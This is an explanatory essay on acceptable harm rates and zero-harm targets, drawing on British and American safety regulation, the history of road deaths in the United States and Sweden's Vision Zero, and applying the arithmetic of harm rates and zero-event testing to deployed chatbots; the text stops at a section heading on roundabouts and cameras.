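# Acceptable harm rates and zero-harm targets for deployed AI systems

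## What an acceptable harm rate and a zero-harm target are

In the late 1990s, a person in Great Britain had about a 1 in 1.5 million chance each year of dying from the use of gas, whether by fire, explosion or carbon monoxide poisoning. In a population of roughly 57 million, that meant about 38 deaths a year. The rate comes from *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), in which the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, explains how it decides which risks to allow. HSE put the risk from gas below the level that people often regard as broadly acceptable.

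An acceptable harm rate is a rate of harm that somebody with the power to act has decided, openly or by default, to leave alone. The harm rate itself is the number of harmful events divided by a stated amount of use: deaths per person per year for gas, crashes per million miles for cars, dangerous answers per million conversations for an AI chatbot. The amount of use is the exposure. Multiplying the two gives the count:

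count = rate × exposure

If a chatbot gives a dangerous answer once in a million conversations, and people have 100 million conversations with it each week, it gives 100 dangerous answers a week. If use doubles, the number of dangerous answers doubles too, even though the chatbot is no worse than before.

A harm rate also needs to specify severity, because bruises and deaths should not be counted together. Ibrahim Habli, a safety researcher at the University of York, uses the standard technical definition of risk, which is the likelihood of harm multiplied by its severity. In *On the Meaning of AI Safety* (2024), he defines AI safety as "freedom from unacceptable risk of harm caused by the use of AI" and asks to whom the risk is unacceptable. That question matters in the gas example, where 1 in 1.5 million was the average risk across everybody, but tenants whose landlords skipped the safety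 checks on their heaters faced a greater risk. HSE kept taking enforcement action to protect those tenants, regardless of the average.

Engineers distinguish an activity's inherent risk, before any safeguards, from its residual risk, which remains with safeguards in place. A harm tolerance is a limit on residual risk. It is the most harm of a defined kind that a decision-maker will allow before it must act.

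Gas deaths are also a chronic diffuse harm, one that recurs continually and is spread over many separate victims, so no single event shows its size. Regulators can be much stricter about deaths that come all at once. For a major industrial site, HSE proposes that an accident killing 50 or more people is intolerable if it is likely to happen more than once in 5,000 years. If each such accident killed exactly 50 people, a site at the limit would average one death a century. Three hundred such sites would average three deaths a year in total, less than a tenth of the toll from gas. HSE based the limit on the installations at Canvey Island on the Thames, where ministers had judged the risk that remained after improvements to be just tolerable.

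### Five ways to fix a tolerance

The simplest method is to set a ceiling that the harm rate must not exceed. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) does this in its guidance on how manufacturers can show that an airliner's systems are safe enough. A catastrophic failure, one that would kill two or more people and usually destroy the aircraft, should have an average probability of about one in a billion per flight hour or less. The ceiling is about one in 10 million for a failure that could kill or seriously injure a few people, and one in 100,000 for one that significantly reduces safety margins or might cause lesser injuries.

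The one-in-a-billion limit applies to each catastrophic failure condition separately, and an aircraft can have many, so it is not a permitted rate of crashes. The number goes back to the certification of Concorde in the 1960s. British regulators assumed that severe accidents occurred about once in a million flight hours and roughly estimated that the aircraft's own systems caused 10 percent of them. They therefore wanted all catastrophic system failures together to stay below one in 10 million hours. Adding up every hazard turned out to be impractical, so they assumed that there were no more than 100 such failure conditions and gave each an equal share of the limit, which came to one in a billion hours. A fleet that flew 10 million hours a year and reached the combined limit would have one such accident a year on average.

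The FAA has kept these values because the resulting safety record has been acceptable, but it states that they are not accident-rate goals. It also does not accept a calculation alone. As a rule, no single failure may be catastrophic, however low its calculated probability. The regulator sets this type of ceiling, and the manufacturer has to show that the design meets it, which requires a list of the ways the system can fail and a credible probability for each.

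Cost-benefit analysis sets no ceiling on harm in advance. An analyst puts a price on the deaths and injuries that a safeguard would prevent, and recommends the safeguard if the total exceeds its cost. The tolerated harm is whatever remains when further safeguards would cost more than the harm they prevent. The price for deaths is the value of a statistical life, which Harvard's Salata Institute, in *Ignoring Lifesaving When Regulating Air Pollution*, describes as what people will pay for small reductions in their own risk of dying. Suppose 100,000 people would each pay $142 to remove a 1 in 100,000 chance of death. Together they would pay $14.2 million to prevent one expected death, without anyone putting a price on a particular person's life.

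The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), with its later updates, sets the value of a statistical life at $14.2 million for 2025, up from $9.1 million for 2012. At the 2025 value, a road barrier that would prevent five deaths has a benefit of $71 million, so it is worth building for $50 million but not for $100 million.

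The analyst needs to know the cost of the safeguard, how much harm it would prevent and what that harm is worth. The agency in charge decides what the harm is worth, and it can later change that value. In January 2026 the US Environmental Protection Agency stopped calculating the money value of lives saved when it sets limits on fine particles and ozone (Bloomberg Law, *EPA Clean Air Rules to No Longer Gauge Savings to Human Health*, 2026). According to Arnold & Porter's *Cost Benefit Analysis in Clean Air Act Rulemaking* (2026), the agency argued that the money figures conveyed more certainty than was warranted, and said it would still quantify the cuts in emissions. The uncertainty is real, but officials who compare totals in dollars leave out any benefit without a dollar value, and the Salata Institute objects that the agency will now ignore the health benefits. A month later the Consumer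 Product Safety Commission, which regulates household goods, withdrew 2024 guidance that had valued a child's life at twice an adult's. Its notice in the Federal Register (2026) cites the economist W. Kip Viscusi, who had told the commission that he saw "no sound rationale" for the approach.

HSE's more basic objection to relying on cost-benefit analysis alone is that it sets no upper limit on risk, so a large enough benefit to some people could justify almost any danger to others.

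British law gives safety more weight than cost. Under ALARP, short for "as low as reasonably practicable", whoever creates a risk must reduce it until the cost of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. The test comes from a 1949 Court of Appeal judgment, *Edwards v. National Coal Board*. HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* says that spending £1 million to prevent five workers from bruising their knees is obviously disproportionate, while spending the same sum to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people is obviously proportionate. There is no formula for the cases in between, but HSE's guidance on cost-benefit analysis offers rules of thumb. For risks to workers, costs may be up to three times the benefits. For risks to the public, the factor is two when the risk is low and ten when it is high. The $100 million barrier failed the ordinary test because it costs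 about 1.4 times its benefit, but ALARP would probably require someone to build it.

HSE also draws limits around this test, in terms of one person's risk of death:

| Yearly risk of death | How HSE treats it |
|---|---|
| Above 1 in 1,000 for workers, or 1 in 10,000 for the public | Unacceptable whatever the benefits, apart from exceptional cases |
| Between those limits and 1 in a million | Tolerable if the risk is as low as reasonably practicable |
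| Below 1 in a million | Broadly acceptable; HSE would not usually ask for more, though cheap and easy precautions remain a duty |

The upper limits matter less than one might expect, and HSE acknowledges that they "rarely bite". In 1999/2000, for example, construction workers died at a rate of 1 in 21,438, far below the limit for workers. The limits also cap each person's risk but not the total number of deaths. If gas had carried a risk of 1 in 10,000 for everyone in Great Britain, it would have killed 5,700 people a year, which the country would probably not have tolerated. Public concern can also lead to regulation when the risk is low. After four young people died on a canoeing trip in Lyme Bay in 1993, Britain began to license commercial providers of adventure activities, although the historical risk of death was low.

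Under ALARP, the organisation that creates a risk must make the case that it has done enough, and inspectors judge that case mostly by comparing its precautions with established good practice. A new technology may have none, in which case both sides must weigh the risk directly against the cost of reducing it, which requires much better information about both. The limits grew out of the public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station. Sir Frank Layfield, who wrote the inquiry's report, recommended that HSE publish guidelines on tolerable risk, arguing that "the opinion of the public should underlie the evaluation of risk".

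A human benchmark replaces the fixed number with a requirement that the machine's harm rate be no higher than that of people doing the same task under comparable conditions. European transport regulation has a similar principle, GAMAB (from the French for "globally at least as good"), which requires a new system to bring no more risk than existing ones. Using a comparison is appealing because nobody has to name an acceptable number of deaths. But it requires choosing what to compare against and measuring both harm rates over the same kind of exposure, with the same definition of harm.

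Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, found AI developers using human performance, their own previous models and competitors' models as baselines for their systems. They warn that when the baseline keeps moving, the absolute level of risk can rise unnoticed. Habli writes that doctors' past performance may be a poor benchmark for a medical AI system in situations those doctors never faced. A benchmark also limits only the rate of harm, so the total can still rise with use. If a machine causes harm at half the rate a person does but does three times as much work, it harms one and a half times as many people.

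The last option is a target of zero. Setting one requires only a definition of the event that must not happen, without a price on a life or an estimate of the present harm rate. The definition matters because a goal of no deaths permits many accidents that a goal of no accidents would not. A legislature or a company's board can adopt a zero target quickly, but it still has to decide how fast to approach zero and what to give up along the way.

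### Three meanings of zero

A zero-harm target can mean a legal ban, a target with a deadline or a long-term goal, and people who argue about zero harm often have different meanings in mind.

A ban brings the number of harms to zero by ending exposure to the hazard. In 1967 Britain banned the manufacture and use of 2-naphthylamine, a potent carcinogen whose physical properties made exposure very difficult to control. It also prohibits pottery glazes that contain raw lead. HSE treats such bans as rare, and cost was a factor in these, since manufacturers had alternatives and controlling the original hazard would have taken disproportionate effort. A ban is little help when people want to keep the activity, because, according to HSE's guidance on ALARP, nobody can entirely eliminate the risk from an activity without stopping it.

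A dated target is a promise to end a harm by a certain year while continuing the activity that causes it. In 2019 the National Safety Council, an American non-profit, set out to end deaths at work by 2050, when about 5,000 American workers were dying on the job each year. Such a target has a clear test, but the test may come decades later, after the people who set the target have retired.

A long-term goal sets no date for reaching zero, but it has interim targets, which are numerical steps with deadlines. One example is Vision Zero, the road policy that Sweden adopted in 1997 with the goal that nobody should die or be seriously injured in traffic. Suppose a country with 400 road deaths a year aims for 200 within a decade and gets to 250. It has missed the interim target, but its goal is still zero. Even if it had reached 200, it would have had to keep reducing deaths, so 200 was never a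 harm tolerance. Evidence that zero is unattainable by 2050 is a serious objection to a target of zero by that date. It is a weaker objection to a long-term goal, which can still be useful if it reduces the number of harms.

### What a count of zero can show

A system may cause no harm during a test only because the test was short. Under the rule of three, if no harmful event occurs in *n* independent trials, the 95 percent upper bound on the true rate is about 3/*n*. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of no events in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5 percent and solving for *p* gives roughly 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. At any higher rate, at least one event would occur more than 95 percent of the time.

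If a developer runs 3,000 test conversations with a chatbot and finds no dangerous answers, the true rate could still be as high as 1 in 1,000. With 100 million conversations a week, that rate would mean 100,000 dangerous answers each week.

The same rule explains why test flights cannot confirm that an aircraft meets the aviation ceiling. To support a rate of one in a billion per flight hour, a manufacturer would need three billion flight hours without the failure, or about 340,000 years of continuous flight by one aircraft. Engineers therefore have to estimate the rate from how often components fail and how those failures combine.

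The bound holds only if the trials are independent and resemble real use. Three thousand variations on one question provide much less evidence than 3,000 independent trials, and conversations with calm adult testers are weak evidence about teenagers in distress. The factor of three also applies only when testing finds no dangerous answers. One dangerous answer in the same 3,000 conversations would raise the upper bound to about 4.7/*n*, or roughly 1 in 630.

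## How the United States came to accept road deaths

The United States came to tolerate road deaths mostly between 1915 and 1930, without ever choosing an acceptable level of harm. At first, the public was furious. The historian Peter Norton (2007) estimates in *Street Rivals* that traffic accidents killed well over 210,000 Americans in the 1920s, three or four times as many as in the decade before. In cities, about three quarters of the dead were pedestrians.

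### Anger at the car

*Fighting Traffic* (Norton, 2008) argues that city people at the time thought of the street as a place for walkers, streetcars, horse-drawn vehicles and children at play, and saw the car as an intruder. The law largely reflected this view. In 1906 the median state speed limit in cities was ten miles an hour. Most judges defended pedestrians' rights, and according to one safety expert in 1923, juries tended to make the car's owner pay regardless of who caused the accident. Safety parades included floats that portrayed cars as demons, and bereaved parents dedicated public monuments to their children. In 1923 the St. Louis Post-Dispatch wrote that it was "the perjury of a murderer" for a driver who had killed a child to plead unavoidable accident, even if the child had darted into traffic (quoted in an article from the University of Virginia).

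That same year 42,000 people in Cincinnati, more than a tenth of the population, signed petitions for a local law requiring every car to have a governor, a device that limits speed, set to shut off the engine at 25 miles an hour. The law would have made cars much less dangerous but also much less useful. The local car trade paid for a large campaign against it. According to Cincinnati Magazine's *How Automobiles Chased Cincinnati's Pedestrians Onto the Sidewalks*, opponents warned that the law would wall off the city from outside motorists and make it a national joke. They also pointed out that a driver could still coast downhill in neutral at any speed.

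Voters rejected the law by 92,427 to 14,012. At least two thirds of the people who had signed the petitions did not vote for it. They may have changed their minds, stayed at home or been ineligible to vote. Cars killed 103 people in Cincinnati that year and 201 in 1934. Support for governors continued for a while after the vote. In a 1926 survey, 318 police chiefs wanted to make them compulsory and 161 did not, although the speeds the chiefs suggested averaged about 35 miles an hour.

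### How pedestrians took on the blame

According to Norton, the car industry learned from Cincinnati that it had to change what people thought streets were for. One of its tools was the word "jaywalker". A jay was a country bumpkin, and a jaywalker was originally someone who did not know how to walk in a city, sometimes just a person who got in other pedestrians' way. Motor clubs and safety campaigners applied the word to anyone who stepped into the road away from an intersection. In Syracuse in 1913, a man in a Santa suit shouted it at careless pedestrians through a megaphone. In Grand Rapids in 1921, Boy Scouts handed out cards explaining that cutting corners had been fine when traffic was horse-drawn but was now dangerous. At a New York safety parade around 1924, a clown played a jaywalker while a Model T repeatedly bumped into him.

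Ridicule kept pedestrians out of the roadway after rules had failed to do so. When police in Kansas City tried to keep them out, some women hit the officers with parasols. Los Angeles was more careful. In 1924 a traffic commission dominated by car interests hired Miller McClintock, a Harvard doctoral student, to draft a traffic code. The code, which took effect in January 1925, confined downtown pedestrians to crosswalks and made jaywalkers liable to fines. The local automobile club persuaded the city to delay enforcement while the club ran a publicity campaign, with nightly talks on every radio station in the final week. At first, police mostly blew whistles at offenders instead of arresting them, so that passers-by would turn and laugh. Other cities copied the code.

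The industry also tried to influence accident statistics. In 1924 the National Automobile Chamber of Commerce, which represented every major manufacturer except Ford, began giving newspapers blank forms for reporting accidents. It collected the completed forms, assigned blame and sent its conclusions back to the papers. Before the first forms came in, George Graham, who proposed the scheme, had already announced that most accidents were the pedestrian's fault. By November Bruce Cobb, a New York traffic magistrate, had noticed that it was fashionable to blame jaywalkers for 70 to 90 percent of accidents, and he suspected that this was a smoke screen.

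The industry's speeches and trade journals leave little doubt about its aims, but its effect on public opinion is harder to establish. Norton concedes that friendly newspaper coverage in Los Angeles may simply have reflected what readers there already thought. But by 1930 most street users agreed that streets were chiefly for cars, and the deaths had not stopped. The remedies on offer were safety lessons in schools, control of pedestrians, penalties for reckless drivers and better highways, none of which was meant to reduce how much people drove or how fast cars could go.

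### Ralph Nader and the 1966 law

In 1965 the lawyer Ralph Nader published *Unsafe at Any Speed*, which accused car manufacturers of neglecting safety features they knew how to build. He drew attention to the "second collision", in which the people inside a crashing car hit the steering column, the dashboard or the windscreen. The design of the car has a large influence on who survives a crash, even when a driver's mistake may have caused it. General Motors hired private detectives to investigate Nader, and its president apologised to him at a Senate hearing in March 1966.

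That September, President Lyndon Johnson signed the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act. It required the federal government to set safety standards for new vehicles and manufacturers to notify owners of safety defects. The first standards, which applied to cars built from 1968, included rules for seat belts and steering columns that absorb energy in a crash. Manufacturers now had a legal duty to build cars that protected people who made mistakes.

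The act set no limit on the number of deaths and did not try to reduce driving. Streetsblog's *How America's Staggering Traffic Death Rate Became Matter-of-Fact* (2015) summarises a study by Itai Vardi, a Boston University researcher, who argues that Nader's reforms narrowed the debate. In Vardi's account, officials came to blame road deaths on individual mistakes or mechanical failures, and paid little attention to street design or the lack of other ways to travel.

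### Why the deaths stopped causing outrage

Road deaths are a chronic diffuse harm. They happen one or two at a time, in different places, to people who do not know each other. In the 1920s, parades and monuments made these separate deaths visible together to a whole city. Legal History Blog (2012) quotes Norton's remark that a child's death under a car is now "a private loss, to be grieved privately by the family".

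Air crashes prompt a stronger response than road deaths, even though flying is safer. From 1982 to 1986, Americans were 70 times as likely to die on a car trip as on a scheduled flight over the same route, according to the Manhattan Institute. Yet after two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, regulators around the world grounded the model, and the FAA kept it out of service for 20 months. In 2021, crashes on American roads killed that many people in under three days, on average. The number of deaths per crash explains only part of the difference in response. Passengers also have no control over an aircraft, and investigators had traced the 737 MAX crashes to a flight-control system that one company could fix.

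Dependence on cars made it harder to act on any anger about road deaths. When Cincinnati voted on speed limiters, most city families did not own a car, so the law would not have affected them directly. The United States had 2 million drivers in 1913 and 228 million in 2021, so a similar law today would slow down most adults. *Should Law Subsidize Driving?* (Shill, 2020) attributes the car-centred landscape to decades of investment in the shift away from mass transit. Spending on roads also weakened the alternatives, so someone who thinks the death toll is outrageous may still have no other way to get to work.

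Blaming road users gave people a reason to leave the system as it was. In 1933 the Travelers insurance company published a chart that attributed road deaths to individual behaviour and omitted the growth in driving. Braun and Randell (2020) note how often people still cite the claim that human error causes 93 percent of crashes. Even if that figure is right, it is little help in preventing deaths. A driver who glances away at 50 miles an hour makes the same error as one who does so at 20, but is far more likely to kill somebody.

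Reporting deaths as a rate instead of a total also helped Americans accept them. In 1922 the Los Angeles Times blamed the car for nearly 15,000 deaths in the previous year. Vardi found that industry publications preferred to divide deaths by the amount of driving. In 1924 a national safety conference convened by Commerce Secretary Herbert Hoover adopted the industry's preferred measure, deaths per vehicle. Federal agencies later settled on deaths per mile. The National Safety Council's *Car Crash Deaths and Rates* shows that deaths per 100 million miles fell 92 percent, from 18.65 in 1923 to 1.50 in 2021. But the yearly total rose from 4,200 in 1913 to 46,980 in 2021, when Americans drove more than 3 trillion miles.

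The federal road-safety agency, NHTSA, called 1992 "a very good year for traffic safety" because deaths per mile had reached a record low. Traffic killed 39,250 people that year, or about 15 of every 100,000 Americans, which was higher than the rate of about 14 per 100,000 that had angered the Los Angeles Times.

The National Motorists Association, a drivers' group, objects that raw death counts mislead because they ignore how much people drive. Deaths per mile is the better figure for comparing two cars or two roads, while deaths per person shows the road system's effect on a population. The Victoria Transport Policy Institute's *Evaluating Safety and Health Impacts* points out that an increase in driving can cancel out a drop in deaths per mile.

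Each generation also takes the conditions it inherits as its baseline. Norton writes that in 1920 most people who crossed in the middle of a block would have objected to the word "jaywalker", but after 1930 most would have accepted that they were jaywalking. Official forecasts can have a similar effect. NHTSA predicted how many people would die and, when fewer did, counted the difference as lives saved. Vardi argues that this made the predicted deaths look normal. The number of lives saved also depends heavily on the starting point. At the 1923 death rate, the driving Americans did in 2021 would have killed about 586,000 people. Nearly 47,000 died, so by that extreme baseline road safety saved almost 540,000 lives. The inherited baseline has the weakest evidence of all these mechanisms, because the evidence is mostly about how people's language changed.

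### Research on which risks people accept

In *Acceptable Risk*, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff calls the acceptable level of risk perhaps the most widely sought quantity in managing dangerous technologies. In 1969 Chauncey Starr, the dean of engineering at UCLA, tried to infer it from how people behaved. He assumed that society had found a roughly acceptable balance between risk and benefit through trial and error, so existing death rates would show what people accept. He estimated the deaths per hour of exposure for activities such as driving, flying, hunting and using electric power, and compared them with each activity's benefit in dollars, measured by what people spent on it or what it added to their income.

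Starr counted driving as a voluntary risk, and he concluded that people accept voluntary risks about 1,000 times as great as involuntary ones. He also found that the acceptable risk rose with roughly the cube of the benefit, so people would accept about eight times the risk for twice the benefit.

Otway and Cohen (1975), in *Revealed Preferences*, reexamined these relationships and found that the results were very sensitive to Starr's assumptions and to how he handled the data. His starting point is also open to question, because a death rate shows what people put up with given what they know and the alternatives they have. A worker with no bus has little choice but to drive, and a pedestrian hit by a car did not choose the risk at all.

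In *How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (1978), Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and three colleagues asked 76 members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic group, to rate the risks and benefits of 30 activities and technologies, and to say how much risk would be acceptable for each. The participants judged most of the current risks to be too high, which is evidence against the idea that people accept existing death rates. The risks they perceived had little relationship to the benefits they perceived, but they tended to set higher acceptable risk levels for activities and technologies they considered more beneficial.

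The participants also rated each risk on nine characteristics, including whether it was voluntary, familiar and controllable. These reduced to two dimensions, how much dread a risk inspires and how unknown it is. Nuclear power scored high on both, while driving was familiar and felt controllable. The sample was small and far from typical, but the study showed that Starr's single distinction between voluntary and involuntary risks was too crude. A few years later, Cole and Withey reviewed the field in *Perspectives on Risk Perceptions* (1981) and doubted that anyone could identify a socially acceptable threshold.

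More recent work tests whether people judge cars by special rules. Walker, Tapp and Davis (2023), in *Motonormativity*, used a YouGov survey of 2,157 British adults from 2016. Half of them, at random, answered five questions about driving, and the rest answered matching questions about something else. Only 17 percent agreed that people should not drive in crowded areas where others have to breathe the fumes. When the question was about smoking and cigarette fumes, 75 percent agreed. Goddard (2024), in *Windshield Bias, Car Brain, Motornormativity*, repeated the experiment with about 400 Americans:

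| Statement (car version / other version) | Agreed, car version | Agreed, other version |
|---|---|---|
| If a car / belongings left in the street get stolen, it is the owner's fault and the police should not be expected to act | 2% | 36% |
| A delivery driver / chef may bend a few rules for the sake of the business | 9% | 6% |
| Anyone who drives / works has to accept that they could be seriously injured | 75% | 34% |
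| There is no point expecting people to drive / drink less, so society must accept the consequences | 28% | 15% |
| People should not drive / smoke in crowded areas where others breathe the fumes | 20% | 94% |

In Britain, only the question about delivery drivers and chefs made no difference. Non-drivers mostly gave the same answers as drivers, but 31 percent of them would have kept cars out of crowded areas, compared with 18 percent of drivers.

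Walker and colleagues acknowledge that they picked questions likely to reveal a difference. A more serious problem is that the pairs are not equivalent. Driving through a crowded area may get a nurse to a hospital or food to a shop, while smoking there brings no comparable benefit. Someone who weighs the benefits could therefore reject the smoke and accept the exhaust without bias. The experiments show that people apply different standards to cars, but not how much of the difference is unjustified.

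In *Why do cars get a free ride?*, Walker and te Brömmelstroet (2025) put both versions of a partly new set of questions to 2,035 people in Britain, the United States and the Netherlands. The Dutch, who have better alternatives to driving, were less lenient towards cars, and people in rural areas were more lenient, which fits the idea that depending on cars makes people more accepting of the harm they do. But the questions were only weakly related to one another (Cronbach's alpha, a measure of consistency with a maximum of 1, was 0.28), so they may not measure a single attitude. On two of the five pairs of questions, people judged cars more harshly. They were less inclined to say that nothing can be done about traffic deaths than about deaths from disease, and less willing to spend non-drivers' taxes on drivers than non-cyclists' taxes on cyclists.

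### Did the public consent?

*Death and the Car* concludes that car-dependent societies have collectively decided that the freedom to drive is worth the deaths. Planetizen (2024) disagrees, arguing that Americans neither chose nor voted for car dependency. Cincinnati came closest to such a vote, but people there were deciding only on a device that would have limited every car to 25 miles an hour. They could reject the device and still think that 103 deaths a year was far too many. Norton's *Four Paradigms* (2015) warns historians not to infer that Americans of the 1920s tolerated road deaths just because they did not respond as later generations would.

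Full consent to road deaths would mean that people know the toll and judge the benefits of driving to be worth it. Goddard's results suggest something weaker. Three quarters of her respondents accepted that a driver could be seriously injured, but only 28 percent agreed that society has to accept the consequences of driving, and 55 percent disagreed. Most people seem to accept the danger to themselves in order to get around, without approving of the overall toll.

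Some of the remaining acceptance is resignation. In an article from the early freeway era, Time magazine quoted J. T. Blalock, president of the Los Angeles Safety Council, disagreeing with people who believed in an irreducible minimum of accidents: "The irreducible minimum is zero." People resigned to road deaths may support a safety measure as soon as it looks likely to work, so a low level of protest is poor evidence of approval.

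Ignorance also contributes, including ignorance of what other people think. In the survey by Walker and te Brömmelstroet, 66 percent of the Americans believed they supported travel without cars more than others in their area did, and only 8 percent believed they supported it less. The sample was not representative, so some of them may have been right. But if many people who want change wrongly assume they are in the minority, they will keep quiet, and politicians will hear mainly from the other side.

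There is still a serious case that the benefits of cars justified the deaths. Cars gave people access to jobs, hospitals and one another, especially in the countryside. At the Department of Transportation's current value of $14.2 million for a statistical life, the deaths of 2021 represent a loss of about $667 billion, or 21 cents for every mile Americans drove. The benefits would need to exceed roughly that amount to outweigh the deaths. Including injuries and pollution would raise the figure, but many trips are probably worth much more to the people who make them.

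This argument compares all driving with no driving, which was never the choice. The benefits of cars did not depend on rigid steering columns or on letting every car reach 60 miles an hour in a city. The case for a safeguard depends on its cost and how many deaths it prevents. *Risk Within Reason* argues that society does too little to reduce risks like those of driving while it overreacts to some much smaller ones. The total also obscures who bears the risk, since a child on foot bears part of it without benefiting from the trip. Some of the value of driving exists only because the alternatives have disappeared.

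### How smoking lost its acceptance

Public acceptance of a harm can collapse, as it did with smoking. In 1965 about 42 percent of American adults smoked, and they smoked in offices, restaurants and aircraft. The year before, the Surgeon General's advisers had concluded that smoking causes lung cancer. That finding led to warning labels and a ban on broadcast advertising, but smoking was still allowed almost anywhere because people could still see the danger as the smoker's own choice.

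Evidence of harm to others changed that. In 1986 the Surgeon General concluded that second-hand smoke causes lung cancer in healthy nonsmokers. Congress banned smoking on short domestic flights from 1988 and on nearly all domestic flights from 1990, and states and cities later extended bans to workplaces, restaurants and bars. By the early 2020s only about 12 percent of adults smoked. The 94 percent of Goddard's respondents who objected to smoking in crowded places were expressing a norm only a few decades old.

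Car crashes had killed bystanders from the start, so proof of harm to others cannot fully explain why the country restricted smoking but accepted road deaths. Most adults did not smoke even in 1965, so a ban in restaurants did not restrict them. Smokers could also step outside for a cigarette, while commuters in a city built around the car have no such easy alternative to driving.

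## Sweden's zero-death goal: design and results

On 9 October 1997 Sweden's parliament adopted Vision Zero, the goal of no deaths or serious injuries in traffic. According to *Public road safety policy change and its implementation* (Belin, 2012), the decision also required Sweden to adapt the design of its road system to that goal. The vote was 271 to 15. All the votes against came from the Green Party, which supported the goal but wanted specific sub-goals, particularly for children.

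### Where the goal came from

The idea reached the government at a meeting on 26 January 1995. Ines Uusmann, the minister responsible for transport, asked the managers of the Swedish Road Administration what the country's long-term target for road deaths should be. Claes Tingvall, an injury researcher who had recently become the agency's director of traffic safety, answered "Zero". In *Vision Zero* (2023), his account of the period, Tingvall recalls that the room went quiet. That evening the head of the agency told him that a safety director who talked about zero could not expect to stay long. But Uusmann, who had a background in workplace safety, wanted to hear more. The agency's head soon resigned after a conflict with her, and his successor gave Tingvall a department to develop the idea.

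Vision Zero replaced a set of goals from 1982, the first of which was to steadily reduce the total number of people killed and injured. Belin, who worked on the new policy with Tingvall, points out in a chapter of the same handbook that this total could fall even if deaths rose, as long as injuries fell by more. The agency also changed its strategy. Tingvall's predecessor, the psychologist Kåre Rumar, had given priority to changing people's attitudes to risk. Tingvall wanted to change roads and cars so that ordinary mistakes would not kill people, and to make their designers ultimately responsible for safety.

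Vision Zero's ethical premise is that nobody should have to die or suffer lifelong injury to travel by road. The Swedish Transport Administration's *This is Vision Zero* compares roads with workplaces, railways and aviation, where people take it for granted that accidents should not kill. Tingvall argued that a road authority should not risk travellers' lives to save time, just as an employer may not risk workers' lives to make a factory more efficient. Swedish planners had previously weighed deaths against shorter journeys in cost-benefit analyses. Under the new policy, people could travel only as fast as safety allowed.

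Vision Zero also changed the engineers' task from preventing crashes to preventing deaths and serious injuries, even if that meant more crashes. Suppose a junction with traffic lights has two deaths and 100 minor injuries over some period, and a roundabout in its place would have no deaths and 110 minor injuries. The roundabout is worse by the first of the 1982 goals, because total casualties rise from 102 to 110, but it is clearly better under Vision Zero.

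### Crash energy and speed limits

Tingvall's team took its engineering from William Haddon, an American physician who argued in the 1960s that injuries occur when the body absorbs more energy than it can withstand. A moving car's kinetic energy is half its mass times the square of its speed:

E = ½mv²

A 1,500-kilogram car travelling at 50 km/h, or 13.9 metres per second, has a kinetic energy of ½ × 1,500 × 13.9², or about 145,000 joules. Doubling the speed to 100 km/h quadruples the energy to about 579,000 joules. The road administration hired the artist Karl Jilg to draw speeds as heights, since a falling object gains energy in proportion to the distance it falls. A crash into a solid wall at 50 km/h is like driving off a ledge about 10 metres high.

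People are injured by the force needed to stop them, which depends on the stopping distance as well as the speed. A belted driver who stops from 50 km/h over 60 centimetres, as the front of the car crumples, decelerates at an average of about 16 times gravity. If the driver instead hits something rigid and stops within five centimetres, the average deceleration is nearly 200 times gravity. A pedestrian has no crumple zone, and a car door has much less depth to absorb a side impact than the bonnet has for a frontal one.

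The highest safe speed therefore depends on which collisions a road allows. Tingvall presented these values in 1995:

| Highest speed | Collision that can still happen | Energy of a 1,500 kg car | Equivalent fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | Car hits a pedestrian | 52,000 joules | 3.5 metres |
| 50 km/h | Car hits the side of another car at a junction | 145,000 joules | 10 metres |
| 70 km/h | Two cars meet head-on | 284,000 joules | 19 metres |
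| 100 km/h or more | None of these, because a barrier separates the two directions | 579,000 joules | 39 metres |

The values assume a car with good crash protection and a sober, belted driver who keeps to the limit. Tingvall concedes that it was hard to confirm they would hold in real traffic. Still, the values gave road authorities a clear choice: build a barrier if they wanted people to drive at 100 km/h, or set the limit at 70.

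Sweden has not fully applied this rule. Eveby and Håkansson (2024) write in *Vision Zero* that roads without a median barrier can have limits of up to 80 km/h, or higher if they carry little traffic. A car has about 31 percent more kinetic energy at 80 km/h than at 70. Tingvall complains that politicians still consider time savings when they set speed limits, although nobody would let parliament decide how much weight a bridge can carry.

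Braking before impact has since become another way to reduce the energy of a crash. One second of hard braking slows a car by about 35 km/h, and a car that slows from 70 to 35 km/h loses three quarters of its kinetic energy.

### The 2+1 road

Sweden's most distinctive measure was a cheap way to prevent head-on crashes. In the 1990s the country had about 3,700 kilometres of main road, mostly 13 metres wide, with fast traffic and no barrier between the two directions. Almost 100 people a year died on these roads, nearly a quarter of all deaths on the national road network, and 400 were severely injured, according to *Evaluation of 2+1 roads with cable barriers* from the state transport research institute, VTI. Motorways would have been safer but were too expensive to build everywhere.

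Tingvall's team proposed fitting three lanes into the existing road width, with a flexible cable barrier between the two directions. The middle lane switches direction every one to three kilometres, so drivers both ways get regular chances to overtake. Road engineers disliked the idea, and only 0.3 percent of residents near the trial site were in favour. Nobody inside the agency would lead the project, so Tingvall brought in a retired engineer. The first of these "2+1" roads opened near Gävle in June 1998. Within weeks, several cars hit the barrier without anyone being injured, and one driver sent the team a cake because she believed the barrier had saved her life. A year later, more than 80 percent of Swedes wanted more such roads.

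*2+1 roads cable barriers Swedish success story*, an early evaluation, found a fatality rate about 80 percent lower than before. It counted only 11 deaths, so allowing for chance alone, the true reduction could have been anywhere from about 64 to 90 percent. For deaths and severe injuries together, the reduction was 55 percent. A case study by iRAP, the International Road Assessment Programme, cites a 63 percent fall in deaths and serious injuries on stretches between junctions, but only a 28 percent fall in crashes with any injury. Such a result can be misleading if authorities pick roads that have just had unusually bad years, because those roads would tend to improve anyway, but correcting for this made little difference.

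Trafikverket (2019) found that motorcyclists had 40 to 50 percent lower risks of death and of death or serious injury on 2+1 roads, although many people had feared that the cables would be deadly for riders. By 2011 Sweden had converted over 2,000 kilometres at a cost of 200 to 300 euros per metre, according to Wengelin (2011).

### Roundabouts, cameras, seat belts and alcohol

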